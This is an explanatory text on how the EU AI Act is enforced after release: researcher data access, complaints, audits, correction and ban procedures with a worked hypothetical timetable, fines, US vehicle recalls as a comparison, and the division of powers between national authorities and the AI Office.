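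A researcher applies for a platform's data through a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For many platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Applicants must show, among other things, that they need the data for their research and will use it for nothing else, according to its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). If they succeed, the coordinator sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes, go to mediation or bring a legal challenge.

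In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the first possible day. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it was independent of commercial interests and would keep the data secure. It also failed to prove that its members were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

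The team had prepared its application to the standard of a research grant. Goanta and Iamnitchi conclude that the team should have treated it as a legal procedure and involved the universities' lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start. They do not think the conditions should be much looser, since the data can reveal a great deal about private individuals and about weaknesses in European elections.

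Researchers had filed almost 50 requests for data by 20 May 2026, but none had yet obtained any (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators had met the platforms on 19 May to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*).

Seven months is too short to judge a new procedure, and careful checks take time. But a similar right under the AI Act would be harder to run. Article 40 covers a small number of very large companies, while high-risk systems come from many providers, including small firms that have never dealt with a research request. The right would also have to include access to the system itself, because data on past decisions, such as those from Sweden, do not show why a program made them.

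### How a finding reaches an authority

A researcher who finds that the CV-ranking program disadvantages women can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. She does not have to be a victim or live in the same country. The authority must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. But Article 85 does not require it to open an investigation, give her a reasoned answer or reply by a deadline, though national procedures may offer her more.

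Article 79, in the text from Osborne Clarke, requires the authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must also inform and cooperate with the fundamental-rights bodies. The authority decides what counts as sufficient, so the quality of the complaint matters. An inspector who receives the matched CVs, scores, dates and account settings can repeat the test within days, but she can do little with a complaint that says only "This software is sexist".

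The researcher can also send her results to an equality body, which can use them to support a request for a test under Article 77. This is probably her strongest option if the results suggest discrimination, because an outsider's suspicion can then lead to an official test.

People affected by a decision can gather evidence too. Article 86 covers decisions based on most kinds of Annex III system. If such a decision significantly affects a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to an explanation from the deployer. The supermarket chain would have to tell a rejected applicant what role the program played and the main elements of the decision. One explanation will rarely prove discrimination, but a trade union that collects 200 of them may notice a pattern.

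Employees often know more than outsiders. An engineer may know that her firm left a bias test out of the technical documentation because it disliked the result. Article 87 applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people from retaliation, such as dismissal, for reporting what they learned through their work. An authority that receives such a report must follow it up and normally give feedback within three months, so a whistleblower can expect a clearer response than someone who complains under Article 85. But the directive was written with employees and contractors in mind, and it is unlikely to help an academic whose account the firm has closed.

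### Auditors hired by the provider

A provider can also pay a private auditor to test its system. In New York City, employers may not use AI to screen staff without a bias audit. An auditor hired by the provider can see the training data and code, talk to the developers and test a copy of the system without breaking any terms of service. The provider can also fix a fault before it harms more people.

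But the firm chooses the auditor, and usually decides what to test and whether to publish the result. It might have the program tested with its default settings without mentioning that most customers change them. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that this arrangement can badly distort results.

Invited testers of AI models are in a similar position. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, commissions their work and decides who gets which task, and that some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. They may do excellent work, but they cannot choose to investigate different questions if they think the company has asked the wrong ones.

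Longpre and colleagues build on earlier work by Raji and others (2022) on how to govern outside audits, including legal protection for auditors. A firm could make a hired audit more credible by letting someone else choose the auditor, publishing the scope in advance and allowing the auditor to publish the results. The Code of Practice takes a small step in this direction by requiring companies to send the AI Office available reports from outside evaluators, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

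### False alarms, misuse and accreditation

Providers worry that a careless study could drive away customers before anyone has checked it. Even a careful study can look like a false alarm if the two sides measure fairness differently. In Amsterdam, the first version of the model wrongly flagged 44% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones, which suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants. But of the people it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and only 33% of the non-Dutch turned out not to need investigating, which suggests bias against the Dutch. Both calculations are correct, and when the groups differ in how often they need investigating, correcting one gap tends to widen another.

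Outside testers should therefore say which measure they used and why it matters to the people affected. The first measure seems more relevant to someone who has done nothing wrong, because it shows their risk of being investigated anyway. An authority will have to decide which measure matters under the law.

Testing could also be misused. A published test might teach fraudsters how to lower their scores, as the Swedish agency feared, and criminals might pose as researchers. The first risk justifies withholding some details, such as the exact weight of each input, but not the error rates for men and women. The Swedish agency never explained how those rates would help anyone cheat. To guard against false researchers, Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on what a tester did, judged afterwards, so anyone who stole data or published a dangerous method too early would lose it.

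With accreditation, an official body would instead decide in advance who may test. It could check testers' skills, independence and data security, and authorities could then give more weight to their results. The EU's car rules have a similar system for recognised third parties, as does Article 40 for researchers. But two experienced academics failed the Article 40 checks, and a newsroom like Lighthouse Reports would normally not qualify because applicants must belong to a research organisation.

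The case for accreditation is strongest when testers want personal data, model weights or access to a provider's own servers, because a careless tester could do serious damage there. It is much weaker when they only send invented CVs to a product that anyone can buy. Others can judge such work on its merits if the testers publish their method and data, as Lighthouse Reports did for Sweden after several academics had reviewed its analysis. An authority should in any case repeat a test before acting on the result, which takes some time but can keep it from basing an order on a mistaken study.

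## From a finding to correction, withdrawal and fines

After an inspector has repeated a researcher's test and confirmed the result, she still has to get the system changed. Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act, in the text from Osborne Clarke, set out how she can. The usual route is Article 79, which covers systems that break the rules and present a risk.

### From suspicion to an order

The procedure starts once the authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. Article 79 takes its definition of risk from the market surveillance regulation, which counts only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for a product's purpose and normal use. Any program that ranks applicants will make some mistakes, so the authority needs signs of something worse, such as mistakes that mostly affect one group.

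The authority must then evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements, so an inspector who starts with a complaint about bias may end up finding faults in the logs. The authority must pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, and the companies involved must cooperate with it.

If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. *Withdrawal* stops further supply, while *recall* also applies to copies that customers already have and, for software, can simply mean disabling them. The authority will usually order the provider to act, but it may order a deployer instead if the fault lies in the deployer's own settings.

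The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter period. Under Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, it must normally give the operator at least ten working days to comment before issuing the order. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the operator afterwards. It must also state the exact grounds for the order and explain how to appeal.

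### A timetable for an admissions tool

Suppose that in January 2028 a software firm starts selling a program that ranks university applicants by how likely they are to finish their degree. Universities in the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland buy it. A Dutch students' union suspects that the program marks down applicants who took an extra year to finish school, many of whom needed the year because of illness or disability.

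| Date | Step | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2028 | The students' union complains to the Dutch authority | None |
| 3 April 2028 | The authority finds sufficient reason and starts its evaluation | None |
| 4 September 2028 | The authority sends its findings to the firm for comment | At least 10 working days, so until 18 September |
| 25 September 2028 | The authority orders the firm to correct the program | "Without undue delay" |
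| 16 October 2028 | The firm's time to correct it runs out | At most 15 working days after the order |
| 18 October 2028 | The authority provisionally bans the program in the Netherlands and notifies the Commission and the other Member States | "Without undue delay" |
| 10 January 2029 | The Belgian authority objects | 3 months after the notification, so until 18 January |
| 18 April 2029 | Last day for the Commission's decision | 6 months after the notification |

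By September, the authority has found that the training data contained almost nobody who had taken an extra year, and that the firm never tested the program on such applicants. In the authority's own test of 400 matched pairs, the program recommended 52% of the applicants without an extra year and 40% of the otherwise identical applicants with one. In its letter of 4 September, the authority also warns of a possible ban, so that the firm can comment on both measures at once.

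On 13 October, the firm reports that it has removed the number of school years from the program's inputs. The authority submits 400 new pairs and still finds a gap of nine percentage points, because the program now relies on the applicants' ages, which reveal the extra year. The authority concludes that the correction is inadequate and imposes the ban.

A deadline of 15 working days makes this kind of failure more likely, because it gives a firm enough time to delete an input or disable a feature but rarely enough to collect new data, retrain the program and test it properly. A larger change may also require a new conformity assessment. A firm that wants to keep selling will therefore tend to make the quickest change it can defend. It is safer to withdraw the program until a better version is ready.

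The authority must describe the fault, the risk and the firm's arguments in its notification. It must also say whether the problem comes from a prohibited practice, a breach of the high-risk or transparency requirements, or shortcomings in a technical standard. If neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified. Authorities elsewhere must then take appropriate measures in their own markets.

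In the example, the Belgian authority objects because it believes the remaining gap reflects real differences in who finishes a degree. Under Article 81, the Commission must consult the Dutch authority and the firm, then decide whether the ban is justified. It has six months from the notification of the ban, so an objection on the last possible day leaves it only three. If the Commission upholds the ban, all Member States must restrict the program. If it also finds that a flawed standard caused the problem, it must start the EU procedure for challenging that standard. If it rejects the ban, the Netherlands must lift the ban.

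The whole case takes more than 13 months. The longest part is the authority's investigation, for which Article 79 sets no deadline. A Belgian university that sends out its offers in early April 2029 could still have used the program to choose its students. The firm must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU, but a firm that denies there is a fault may do nothing abroad until another authority forces it to.

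The limits are much shorter for prohibited practices, such as recognising students' emotions without a medical or safety reason. Other authorities have 30 days to object, and the Commission must decide within 60 days of the notification. With the same starting date, the dispute would end in mid-December.

None of these steps reopens earlier decisions. An applicant whom a university rejected in spring 2028 would have to use its appeals procedure or sue under equality law.

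### Wrong classification and missing papers

Article 80 applies when a provider has declared an Annex III system not high-risk and the authority has sufficient reason to disagree. Suppose the firm registered its admissions tool as exempt on the grounds that it only sorts applications into three folders. If the folders are labelled strong, average and weak, the authority will probably conclude that the tool profiles applicants and is high-risk. It must then order the firm to bring the tool into compliance, which means writing the technical documentation and carrying out the conformity assessment that the firm skipped.

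The authority sets the deadline for correction, and Article 80 does not impose the 15-day maximum. A firm that misses the deadline faces a fine, and the authority can provisionally ban the program, as it can under Article 79.

The firm also faces a fine if it deliberately misclassified the program to avoid the requirements, even if it corrects the classification promptly. The authority would have to prove this intention. An internal message suggesting that the firm call the program "preparatory" to avoid testing it would be strong evidence, but few firms will leave one. Article 80 provides for no fine if the firm made an honest mistake and corrects it in time. Firms that are unsure whether they qualify for the exemption therefore have some reason to claim it and wait to see whether anyone objects.

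Article 83 deals with formal defects. These include a missing or wrongly used CE marking, a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity, a missing registration, unavailable technical documentation, and a non-EU provider's failure to appoint a representative. The authority orders the provider to correct the defect and sets a deadline. If the defect persists, the authority must restrict or prohibit sales, or have the system withdrawn or recalled.

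This is the easiest case to prove, because the authority doesn't have to test the program or show that it harms anyone. A small authority could begin by asking 50 providers for their technical documentation and acting against those that have none. But the list covers only documentation that is unavailable, so it doesn't cover a file with a vague sentence under every heading. To challenge such a file, the inspector has to show that its content fails the Act's requirements, which takes far more work.

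### A system that passed and still has to change

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that present a risk even though they comply with the Act. After evaluating the system under Article 79 and consulting the fundamental-rights body concerned, the authority must require the operator to remove the risk.

Suppose a more careful firm trains its admissions tool on representative data, tests it on every relevant group and follows all the published standards. The tool is good but, like any such tool, underrates some applicants. Then all five universities in a region buy it. An applicant whom one university underrated could previously try the other four, but now the same tool ranks her low at all five. Each copy matches the documentation, and no conformity assessment of a single copy would have revealed the problem. The authority could require the universities to have staff read a sample of low-ranked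 applications, or require the firm to help them use different criteria.

Of these articles, Article 82 matters most to the relation between the two stages of control, because it lets authorities act against a system even when its provider has not breached the requirements. If they could act only against breaches, a provider could answer every complaint by pointing to the conformity assessment it had passed, and the second stage would mainly serve to find mistakes in the first. Under Article 82, the assessment proves at most that the provider met the requirements, and does not give it a permanent right to sell the system unchanged. The presumption of conformity therefore does not protect a provider from an order to remove a risk. This is how the law carries out the White Paper's proposal that prior assessment should be "without prejudice" to later enforcement.

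Providers can object that this undermines legal certainty. A company that has spent two years meeting the requirements, and perhaps paid a notified body, needs to know that it can sell the result. Fundamental rights add to the uncertainty, because any program that ranks people puts someone's rights at some risk. One authority may tolerate a gap between groups that another considers unacceptable. Article 82 also extends to "other aspects of public interest protection".

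Several safeguards protect against this. The definition of risk excludes harm that is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The firm can comment on the proposed order and appeal against it. The Member State must immediately inform the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified. An order under Article 82 also applies only to future conduct, so the firm has to change its program but hasn't broken the law by selling the earlier version.

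The Commission's review is the weakest safeguard. Article 82 requires it "without undue delay" but, unlike Article 81, sets no six-month limit, so a small firm could lose its customers while it waits for the review.

The objection is strongest when a published standard allows a certain gap between groups and an authority uses Article 82 to demand a smaller one from a single firm, since its competitors could keep selling programs with the same gap. In that case, changing the standard for everyone would be fairer. The objection is much weaker when the risk comes from something the first assessment could not have covered, such as five universities choosing the same program, because a provider cannot reasonably expect an assessment to account for facts that did not yet exist.

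### How large the fines are

Authorities can punish the company with fines, in addition to issuing orders about the system. Article 99 sets maximum fines for three kinds of breach. For most companies, each maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is *higher*. For SMEs, it is whichever is *lower*.

| Breach | Maximum | Large company with turnover of €2 billion | SME with turnover of €4 million |
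|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €280,000 |
| Main duties of providers, deployers and others, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €120,000 |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €40,000 |

In 2026, the European Parliament and Council extended the lower maximum to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. They reasoned that these companies struggle with administrative burdens much like smaller ones. The Act sets separate maximums of €1.5 million and €750,000 for EU institutions. The Commission can also fine providers of general-purpose models.

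For a small firm, losing the right to sell is often a greater threat than the fine. In the earlier example based on Shavell's model, extra bias testing cost a provider €200,000. If an SME with a turnover of €4 million skips the testing, it can be fined at most €120,000 for breaching its duties. Even if the firm were certain to be caught, the fine alone would not make the testing worthwhile, but a ban on its only product would.

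The low maximum for misleading replies is harder to defend. A firm that hides a damaging test report may avoid a fine of up to 3% of its turnover by risking one of up to 1%. The authority can take the concealment into account when it sets the fine for the main breach, because it must consider how far the firm cooperated and whether the breach was intentional. It must also consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, any profit from the breach, and fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct. A firm that reports its own breach can expect a lower fine, which gives its engineers some reason to write down the problems they find.

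Member States set penalties for breaches that Article 99 does not list, and may use warnings and other measures besides fines. They also decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. A private university that ignores the instructions for the admissions tool could therefore be fined millions of euros while a public one in the same country pays nothing, although the authority could order both to stop.

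### When product law takes over

For products in Section A of Annex I, Article 74(4) of the AI Act replaces the procedures in Articles 79 to 83 with those in the product's own law, if those procedures have the same aim and protect people equally well. An authority that finds a dangerous fault in the AI of a surgical robot would normally use the procedures for medical devices. This spares the manufacturer two parallel cases over one fault, but the authority first has to decide whether the protection is equivalent. That may be difficult if the robot injures nobody but works less well on women, because product laws mostly concern safety.

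Products in Section B, such as cars, have their own rules for approval and recalls. The United States does not require cars to be approved before sale, so its experience shows how much a regulator can achieve by relying on checks after release.

### American cars: certification by the manufacturer

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale. It can investigate vehicles on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect, but manufacturers usually announce the recall themselves once NHTSA shows them its evidence.

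On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, cars without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified them (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). One question is how far Tesla relied on its own view that some safety standards do not apply to such a car. Relying on that view resembles a provider's decision under the AI Act that its system is not high-risk, and in both cases the authority examines the company's reasoning only after release. But the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a file with prescribed contents ready, whereas NHTSA opened its audit to find out what process and technical data Tesla had relied on.

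### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In June 2022, NHTSA expanded an investigation into whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489, for instance because there was too little information or another driver was at fault.

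The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to react. In 145, the car left a wet or otherwise slippery road. In 111, it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Drivers had apparently misused the system in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot made drivers confident but did too little to keep them attentive.

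An assessment before release could have checked how often the car warned an inattentive driver. Predicting how many drivers would stop watching the road after months without trouble would have been much harder, so the investigation after release had an advantage there. But 18 months passed between the investigation's expansion and the recall, and Tesla's customers used Autopilot throughout.

NHTSA began discussing its findings with Tesla in October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of about 2.03 million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It sent out a software update with five parts:

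- An optional setting to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
- Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs on ordinary roads.
- More monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings.
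- Larger and higher warnings on the screen of two models.

### Did the update work?

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened a new one, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Cars with the update had already been in 20 crashes of the kinds NHTSA had identified before. More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

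By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure shows that the cars have the new software, but not whether the software changed how drivers behave, as it was meant to. The same figure would be stronger evidence of a fix in a recall for a faulty brake part, because fitting a sound part normally removes the defect.

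*Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) gives NHTSA's reasons for doubting Tesla's update. NHTSA's test centre had compared cars before and after the update, with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began. Drivers of recalled cars had to switch on the single-pull setting themselves, and could switch it off, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the sensitivity of one of the new attention checks after releasing it, so NHTSA was evaluating a slightly different update from the one Tesla had first installed.

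Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes. If wet-road crashes then became rarer, NHTSA could not easily tell which update had caused the drop. NHTSA asked Tesla why these changes had not been part of the recall.

The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the cars had driven. NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage with and without Autopilot in use, and with and without the recall update. Even with these figures, crashes are so rare that it takes many of them to measure an improvement. Suppose an update prevents one crash in five. If there are *N* crashes before the update, there should be about 0.8*N* over the same distance afterwards. The variance of a count of rare, independent events is roughly equal to the count itself, so the standard error of the difference is √(*N* + 0.8*N*). As in the earlier calculation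 for CVs, the difference must equal 2.80 standard errors:

0.2*N* = 2.80 × √(1.8*N*)

*N* = 2.80² × 1.8 / 0.2² ≈ 353

The regulator would need about 350 crashes before the update and 280 afterwards to find out whether the update was modestly useful. That would mean letting hundreds of crashes happen, so the regulator has good reason to rely on tests and warning data as well.

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem with a simpler fault. They sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove past it. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made its updates. Topka, an official at the regulator,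 wrote to Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it had found a suitable fix (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

Waymo filed a formal recall in December. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the update had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This shows that the regulator could not treat the company's report of a completed fix as evidence that the fault was gone. The update may still have had some effect, since the cars may have met many more school buses in the following year.

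Authorities under the AI Act will face the same question, because Article 79 allows a provisional ban only if the operator has not taken "adequate" corrective action in time. The Act does not say how an authority should determine whether the action was adequate, and it does not require a second check some months later. Software that ranks people is easier to recheck than a car, since the inspector can submit hundreds of new applications within days instead of waiting for accidents. But she needs the version number and a copy of the corrected program, or the firm could pass her test and change the settings back a month later.

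## Which authority acts, and whether it has the means

An inspector can recheck a corrected program only if her authority is responsible for it and employs people who can run the test. The AI Act divides responsibility for AI systems among national authorities, mostly by sector. In July 2026, lawmakers gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some systems.

| System | Authority that normally supervises it |
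|---|---|
| CV-ranking program from an ordinary software firm | The market surveillance authority that the country designates for recruitment software |
| AI in a surgical robot | The authority for medical devices |
| Credit-scoring program that a bank builds for itself | The bank's financial supervisor |
| Face recognition that a police force uses | The data protection authority, or another authority that meets the same conditions |
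| Any system that an EU agency uses | The EDPS |
| Hiring assistant that an AI company builds on its own general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| Candidate-ranking feature inside a very large online platform | The AI Office |

A financial supervisor is responsible for an AI system only if the system is directly connected with financial services. If a bank uses a CV-ranking program to hire cashiers, the authority for recruitment software has to check it, although the financial supervisor knows the bank much better. If a software firm sells a scoring program to a bank, the financial supervisor can check how the bank uses it, but the law's wording leaves some doubt about who supervises the firm.

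### One regulator or fifteen

Article 70 requires each Member State to designate at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, which must work independently and impartially. If a state has several market surveillance authorities, one serves as the single point of contact for the public and for other countries. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to do this.

By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU Member States had told the European Commission who their single point of contact was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. In August, the Commission said that effective enforcement would depend on Member States properly designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources. A country without a contact point may still have a working authority, but people there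 will find it harder to know where to complain.

A bill that Germany's government adopted in February 2026 would concentrate supervision in the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency would supervise every system that no specialist authority covers, including recruitment software, and would house a centre of AI expertise for the other authorities. Product authorities and the financial supervisor would keep their own fields. An independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise sensitive systems used by the police, migration authorities and courts, a task that Germany's data protection authorities had wanted.

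In September 2025, Ireland designated 15 existing bodies to share enforcement of the AI Act, including the central bank, the medical devices regulator and the Data Protection Commission. The government then planned a new national AI office to coordinate them. Spain had already set up a dedicated agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act was final.

The Irish design makes good use of what each authority knows. A medical devices inspector understands how surgeons work and which errors injure patients, and she has contacts in hospitals. But few people can design a bias test or examine a trained model, and governments compete for them with companies that pay more. A country that can afford 15 such specialists can put them all in one office or place one in each of 15 authorities. A lone specialist has nobody to check her calculations, and her authority can't test anything while she is away. The Irish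 plan therefore depends heavily on whether the new office employs enough specialists to lend to the other authorities.

### What moved to the AI Office

Under the original Act, the AI Office could monitor systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus gave the Office sole responsibility for monitoring these systems and extended that responsibility to companies in the same group. It also added every AI system that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act.

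For systems built on a company's own model, the European Parliament and Council left four groups with national authorities:

- AI related to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices and cars.
- AI for critical infrastructure, such as power and water.
- AI that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide, as far as it falls under Article 74(6).
- AI for the administration of justice.

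The third exception appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions, but the rules for police and border authorities are in Article 74(8). Lawmakers clearly meant to leave police systems to national authorities, and the cross-reference does not achieve this. The mistake will seldom matter, because few police forces develop their own general-purpose models.

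None of the four exceptions applies to systems in very large platforms and search engines. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, bringing the number of these services to 28 (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). ChatGPT was the first chatbot on the list, and the Commission classified it as a search engine (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). It would have come under the AI Office anyway, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. The designation matters more for platforms that use another company's model. LinkedIn, for example, is a very large platform, so the AI Office would supervise a candidate-ranking feature there whichever company's model it used.

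Ownership can also determine which authority is responsible. Suppose the firm that sells the CV-ranking program has licensed its model from a large AI company. The national authority supervises the firm. If the AI company buys the firm, supervision moves to Brussels, although the program and its customers stay the same.

After the takeover, the supermarket chain would still be supervised by the national authority, because the AI Office's exclusive responsibility covers deployers only if they are the provider or belong to the same group. The AI Office would check how the firm built and tested the program, and the national authority would check how the chain used it. If the chain's own shortlist cut-off makes a weakness in the model worse, each authority can see only part of the cause unless they share their evidence.

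A rejected applicant will probably not know who made the program, who made the model underneath it or whether the two companies belong to the same group, but would need to know all three to complain to the right authority. The AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the providers it supervises, while complaints about the chain go to the national authority.

### Requests, inspections and outside auditors

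Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and set out more detailed rules for some of them. The Office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation.

The Office can ask for information by *simple request* or by *decision*. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, the answer must be correct. It has to obey a decision, and can be fined for an incomplete answer as well as a misleading one, but it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice. A simple request is quicker and friendlier, but a decision makes more sense if the Office expects resistance.

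During an inspection, officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help and can call the police where appropriate. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. But the judge may not ask whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Office's file, because only the Court of Justice can review the legality of the decision.

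The power to enter premises applies only inside the EU. An AI company may have only lawyers and salespeople in Dublin while its engineers and test results are in California. For such a company, remote inspections and the power to order access to a system will matter more than a visit.

The Office can also have a national authority carry out an inspection on its behalf. It can bring in outside experts and auditors, or borrow investigators from national authorities that agree to lend them. If an investigation requires access to a public body's data or AI system, the national authority must assist.

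Very large platforms must already assess their risks and undergo audits under the Digital Services Act. In a recital to the Omnibus, lawmakers call those assessments and audits the first point of entry for checking AI systems within the platforms. But under the same recital, authorities may use information obtained under the Digital Services Act to enforce the AI Act, or vice versa, only if the company agrees. An official who reads about a biased hiring feature in a platform's audit may therefore have to request the same facts again under the AI Act.

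*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface sees a similar gap between the teams that enforce the two laws. She recommends that they connect their risk assessments and develop a shared risk matrix.

### Commitments, orders and daily payments

A company under investigation can offer *commitments*, such as retraining its hiring assistant and publishing the error rates for different groups. If the AI Office accepts them, it makes them binding and closes the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change materially, or if the company breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or false information. Commitments can correct a system sooner than a long dispute would. But nobody then decides whether the company broke the law, so other providers learn less about what the law requires. The same thing happened when Sweden's data protection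 authority closed its inquiry into the benefits model without a ruling.

If the Office finds a breach, it must first send the company its preliminary findings. It can then order the company to comply within a "reasonable period". A national authority acting under Article 79 can allow at most 15 working days. The Office's more flexible deadline gives a company time to retrain a model properly, but also leaves more room to negotiate a delay.

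The AI Office's fines have the same maximums as national fines, but it can impose them for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions that Article 99 does not list.

The Office can also impose *periodic penalty payments*, which add up for each day a company refuses to cooperate or carry out an order. The limit seems to be 5% of average daily turnover, though the sentence that sets it is awkwardly worded. A company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion takes in about €5.5 million a day, so it would pay up to €274,000 a day. At that rate, the payments would reach 3% of annual turnover, the maximum fine for most breaches, after 219 days.

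The company may see the Office's evidence under agreed terms that protect business secrets. It can also appeal against a fine or periodic payment, which the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase. The Office must publish its decisions, including the company's name and any penalty.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. On 12 October 2026, it published draft rules on this time limit and on access to the case file. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a limit of ten, and that companies would get access to the file only through outside advisers. The consultation ran until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

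### How a national authority can involve the AI Office

Suppose the Portuguese authority receives complaints about a hiring assistant that an AI company has built on its own model. The authority cannot order the company to change the assistant, but Article 75(2a) lets it ask the AI Office to look into them. In its request, it must name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules it thinks the company has broken and give sufficient reasons for its suspicion.

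The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request. Within four months, it must announce that it will act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must keep the Portuguese contact point informed of major developments. It must also notify a national authority before it bans, withdraws or recalls a system in that authority's market.

The request has to go through the country's single point of contact, so a Member State that has not designated one lacks the channel the article provides.

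Providers report serious incidents by a different route, to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its EU representative is based. If the company's representative is in Dublin and its assistant excludes disabled applicants in Portugal, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. The provision does not mention the Portuguese authority, which supervises the employers who use the assistant.

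Article 75(3), in the text from Osborne Clarke, covers cases where a national authority is responsible for a system but can't get enough information about the model inside it. The CV-ranking firm, for example, may not know how the AI company trained the model it licenses. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information, it can submit a reasoned request to the AI Office, which can enforce access. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the authority disagrees about what is relevant, this article gives it no other way to get the information.

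Some general-purpose systems, such as a chatbot that employers can use directly to rank applicants, have high-risk uses. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, Article 75(2) requires it to evaluate the system with the AI Office.

### Separate powers over the models

Articles 88 to 93 also give the Commission powers over the general-purpose models themselves. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, which it does through the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider under Article 89. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can alert the Office to a model that may pose a risk at EU level.

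The Office can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model through an API or with deeper access, including to source code, and can use outside experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

| | AI systems (Articles 75 to 75d) | General-purpose models (Articles 88 to 93) |
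|---|---|---|
| Example | A hiring assistant | The language model underneath it |
| Duties the Office can enforce now | Prohibitions and transparency | Documentation and copyright, plus safety for the most powerful models |
| Duties still to come | High-risk requirements, from December 2027 | None of the main ones |
| Who supervises other companies that use it | National authorities | National authorities, for the systems built on it |
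| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

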